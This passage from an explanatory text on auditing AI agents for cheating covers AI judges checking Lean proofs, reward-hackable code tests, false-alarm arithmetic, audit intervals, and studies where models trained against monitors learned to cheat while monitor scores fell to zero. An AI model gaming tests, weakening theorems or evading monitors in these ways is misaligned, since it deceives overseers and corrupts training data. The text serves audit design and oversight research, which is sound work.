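The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Gemini sometimes approved a weakened statement. GPT-6 Sol never did, but it rejected faithful statements over harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer in an audit because they only send good work to a person for a second look.

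The percentages are less precise than they look. Only seven of the 98 items were truly formalized, so Gemini's 17.9% comes from one or two wrong verdicts in each run, and GPT-6 Sol recognized 11 of a possible 21. Half the items were missing from the Lean projects, and both judges were very good at noticing this, which raises their overall accuracy.

Running the same judge again doesn't help much, because each model gave the same verdict in all three runs for at least 96 of the 98 items. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every "Formalized" verdict, and Mickus and Petkevičius conclude the same from these figures.

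### Running the code instead of asking about it

An auditor can often tell whether code cheats by running it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined how many of the tests that supply the reward in training accept a wrong solution. In the paper's first version, from June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write wrong *patches* (changes to existing code) that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed on 14 of them, or 28.6%.

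That figure was too high. Rajan compared the text of the patches with the official fixes and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the official fix itself or trivially different from it. He then ran the patches for the other 11 tasks alongside the official fixes on more inputs, and each of those tasks had accepted at least one patch that behaved differently. The corrected figure is therefore 11 tasks, or 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average over three runs rose to 57.8%. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a training environment that looked sound last year may not be sound for a newer model.

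Rajan also had AI models repair the weak tests and judge the repairs. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official fix. An AI judge then assessed whether each test would reject the wrong patch it was meant to catch. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and only 31 of those were right. In one set of repairs, the judge reported seven of eight tasks fixed, but running the tests confirmed just one. These checks took a few hours of computing and cost $14.36 in AI model fees.

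Wrong solutions had also got into real training data. Rajan ran 873 patches that had passed their tasks' tests, taken from sessions used to train an open coding model. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the official fix on a case that the task described. Some differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of items. One AI review judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) wrong. A second review agreed on 56 of those but judged 32 others wrong too. No person labelled any of the patches.

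An audit's result also depends heavily on how much proof it requires. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to write new tests for each program that had passed a benchmark. It kept a test only if the official solution passed it, and a second agent checked that the task required the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 accepted programs, 34.4% broke a requirement of their task. On one benchmark, DeepSWE, the figure was 43.5%. Rajan's audit of accepted DeepSWE programs confirmed errors in only 0.9%, but it examined different models and required three AI verdicts as well as a difference in behaviour. Rajan calls this figure a lower bound. Both audits' figures include honest mistakes, so they are not rates of cheating.

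### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate audit can raise mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of results are cheats, and an audit has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 results:

- 20 are cheats, and the audit flags 18 of them.
- 980 are honest, and the audit flags 49 of them.

Only 18 of the 67 flagged results are cheats, or about 27%. In general, if p is the share of results that are cheats, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flagged results that are cheats is

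pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

These numbers are realistic. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found cheating in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). An AI judge missed 16.7% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. That works out to 15 true alarms and about 35 false ones, so 30% of the alarms were correct.

It would therefore be unfair to treat a flagged agent as a cheat, and a training procedure that punished every flagged result would mostly punish honest work. The audit is still useful because a person has to read only 67 results instead of 1,000. Only two cheats remain among the 933 unflagged results, so the chance that an unflagged result is a cheat is about 0.2%, down from 2% before the audit.

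Reducing false alarms makes an audit's alarms more reliable than catching the last few cheats would. With perfect detection and the same false alarm rate, 29% of the alarms in this example would be right. With 90% detection and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 79% would be. One way to reduce false alarms is to require evidence that anyone can check, such as a failing test that the official solution passes. Alarms are also more reliable where cheating is more common. If 20% of results were cheats, as could happen on hard tasks, 82% of the original audit's alarms would be right.

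### Two checks with the same blind spot

The value of a second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. Suppose each check misses 10% of cheats. Multiplying the two rates, as with the two kernels earlier, gives a combined miss rate of 1%, but this assumes that the cheats the first check misses are no harder than average for the second. Of 1,000 cheats, the first check misses 100. If the second misses half of those, 50 get through, or 5%. If both checks miss exactly the same cheats, the second adds nothing and all 100 get through.

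AI judges seem to share blind spots. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best models, each from a different developer, agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself when it judged the same sessions again (90.1%). This is well above chance, and the models' scores show that they were often wrong, so they must often have been wrong on the same sessions. Using a judge from another developer may therefore help less than one would hope.

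Combining different kinds of check probably works better, although the multiplication doesn't apply to them either. Listing the axioms a proof uses won't reveal any added hypothesis, and comparing statements won't reveal any hidden axiom, so an audit needs both checks, whatever their individual detection rates.

The auditor also has to decide what to do when two checks disagree. For the example with 2% cheating, and assuming independent errors, the two obvious rules give very different results:

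| Rule | Cheats caught | Honest results flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either check objects | 99% | 9.75% | 17% |
| Flag only if both object | 81% | 0.25% | 87% |

The first rule suits work that others will build on, if someone has time to investigate the alarms. The second is better for deciding whether to distrust an agent's other work.

### How often to audit

The following calculation uses a simple model, made for this text with invented costs, to show how the cost of auditing trades off against the cost of repairs.

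Suppose that audits take place every k cycles and catch everything. A cheat in the last cycle before an audit affects no later work, and a cheat just after an audit affects k − 1 further cycles. If every cycle is equally risky, the average is (k − 1)/2. Let a be the cost of an audit, r the cost of repairing each affected cycle, and c the chance of a cheat in any one cycle. The average cost per cycle is then

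C(k) = a/k + cr(k − 1)/2.

The first term falls as audits become rarer, and the second rises. (Someone also has to redo the cheating cycle itself, but that costs the same however long the cheat goes unnoticed, so it doesn't affect the choice.) To find the lowest cost, set the derivative to zero:

−a/k² + cr/2 = 0, so k = √(2a/(cr)).

Take r = 60 minutes and c = 0.02. For a 10-minute audit, k = √(20/1.2) ≈ 4.1, so the audit should run about every fourth cycle. For a 30-second audit, k ≈ 0.9, which means every cycle. The cost in minutes per cycle is:

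| Audit every | 10-minute audit | 30-second audit |
|---|---|---|
| cycle | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 cycles | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 cycles | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 8 cycles | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 cycles | 11.9 | 11.4 |

Small departures from the best interval make little difference. Running the 10-minute audit every three or five cycles instead of every four adds less than 15 seconds per cycle. But waiting 20 cycles between audits takes more time overall than auditing every cycle, even for the slow audit.

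Comparing C(1) with C(2) also shows that an audit is worth running in every cycle if it takes less time than cr, which here is 72 seconds. On a small project, comparing statements or listing axioms takes less time than that. A careful review usually takes longer, so it makes sense to run the automatic checks in every cycle and review the work every few cycles.

### Where the model goes wrong

No audit catches everything. If each audit has a chance d of finding a cheat, the cheat survives (1 − d)/d audits on average, and each of these adds k affected cycles. The best interval becomes

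k = √(2a/(cr(2/d − 1))).

With d = 0.5, the 10-minute audit should run about every two cycles instead of every four. This still assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the cheating, and LeanTrail's repeated verdicts suggest otherwise. If an AI judge has approved a weakened theorem once, it will probably approve it again, so running the same audit more often won't help.

False alarms add to the time an audit takes. If 5% of audits raise a false alarm that takes an hour to clear up, each audit takes three minutes longer on average. For the 30-second audit, this raises *a* from 0.5 to 3.5 minutes, and the best interval goes from every cycle to every second or third cycle.

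The chance of cheating also varies. It is higher on hard tasks and can rise sharply once other agents have seen an accepted cheat. Some cheats take more work to repair than others. If an agent has assumed a true lemma as an axiom, someone only has to prove the lemma and the later work stands, but a wrong definition may mean redoing everything that uses it. When many agents share a library, each cycle can add much more than one cycle's worth of damage. And if a cheat has become a training example, editing files won't remove it from the trained model. These are all reasons to audit work before adding it to a shared library or training set, regardless of the formula's result.

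Fixed intervals also let an agent learn when audits happen and cheat between them. An auditor could instead audit each cycle with probability 1/k, which takes the same time on average. But a cheat then affects an average of k − 1 later cycles, twice as many as with fixed intervals, so the best rate for the 10-minute audit is about one cycle in three.

Auditors can also save money by examining only some of the results in a cycle. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues audited up to three randomly chosen programs per task, then ran the resulting tests on the task's other programs. This found 72.4% of the faulty programs that the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost (about $1.40 per program instead of about $9). However, the full audit supported only 49.2% of the sampled audit's objections. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to tasks with vague descriptions, where a test based on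 one program's fault can reject another program based on a different reading of the description. Sampling therefore works well as a first pass, as long as someone rechecks the programs it flags.

### When the audit becomes the target

Developers can use an audit's verdict as part of the reward in training, as Meituan did with its structure check, but the model could then learn to game the audit too. *hacktrace* (2026) calls this a feedback loop, because training changes the behaviour that the audit has to detect.

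Experiments support the objection. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding problems with a loophole and penalized it whenever a monitor flagged its answer. In most runs the model learned to cheat anyway, even though the monitors had been accurate before training began. Simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time worked as well or better, because a model can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones.

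A monitor's score can also fail to show how much a model cheats. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model six times against scores that were supposed to indicate cheating. By the end, the typical score was zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed that the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%.

Whether an audit keeps working depends on how training uses it. According to *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), monitors that had only adjusted the reward still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of known cheats after training, with few false alarms. When training instead adjusted the model directly to lower a monitor's score, that monitor no longer flagged any of them. Wong and colleagues also studied a task in which a model learned to agree with patients' wrong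 diagnoses. They reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole by using a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems.

The usual reply to the objection is to keep some audits out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for passing them. This is sound advice, but in three runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other AI judges kept out of training fell by 30 to 34%. What fooled the training judge evidently fooled the others too. The reserved audit should therefore be a different kind of audit from the one used in the reward, as with Zhou and Tao's hidden tests.

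Some audits should still be used in training, because otherwise the model would keep earning rewards for cheats that a simple check could have caught. Exact checks are the best ones to include in the reward, because a proof that passes a complete check of its axioms has no forbidden axiom, however hard the model was trained to pass. But the model may switch to a shortcut that the check doesn't cover, such as adding a hypothesis, and the reserved audit is meant to catch that.

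Even an audit kept out of training becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between models. If they train ten versions of a model and keep the one with the best audit result, they have selected for passing the audit, even though they never rewarded any version for it. After enough rounds of selection, they need new hidden tests.
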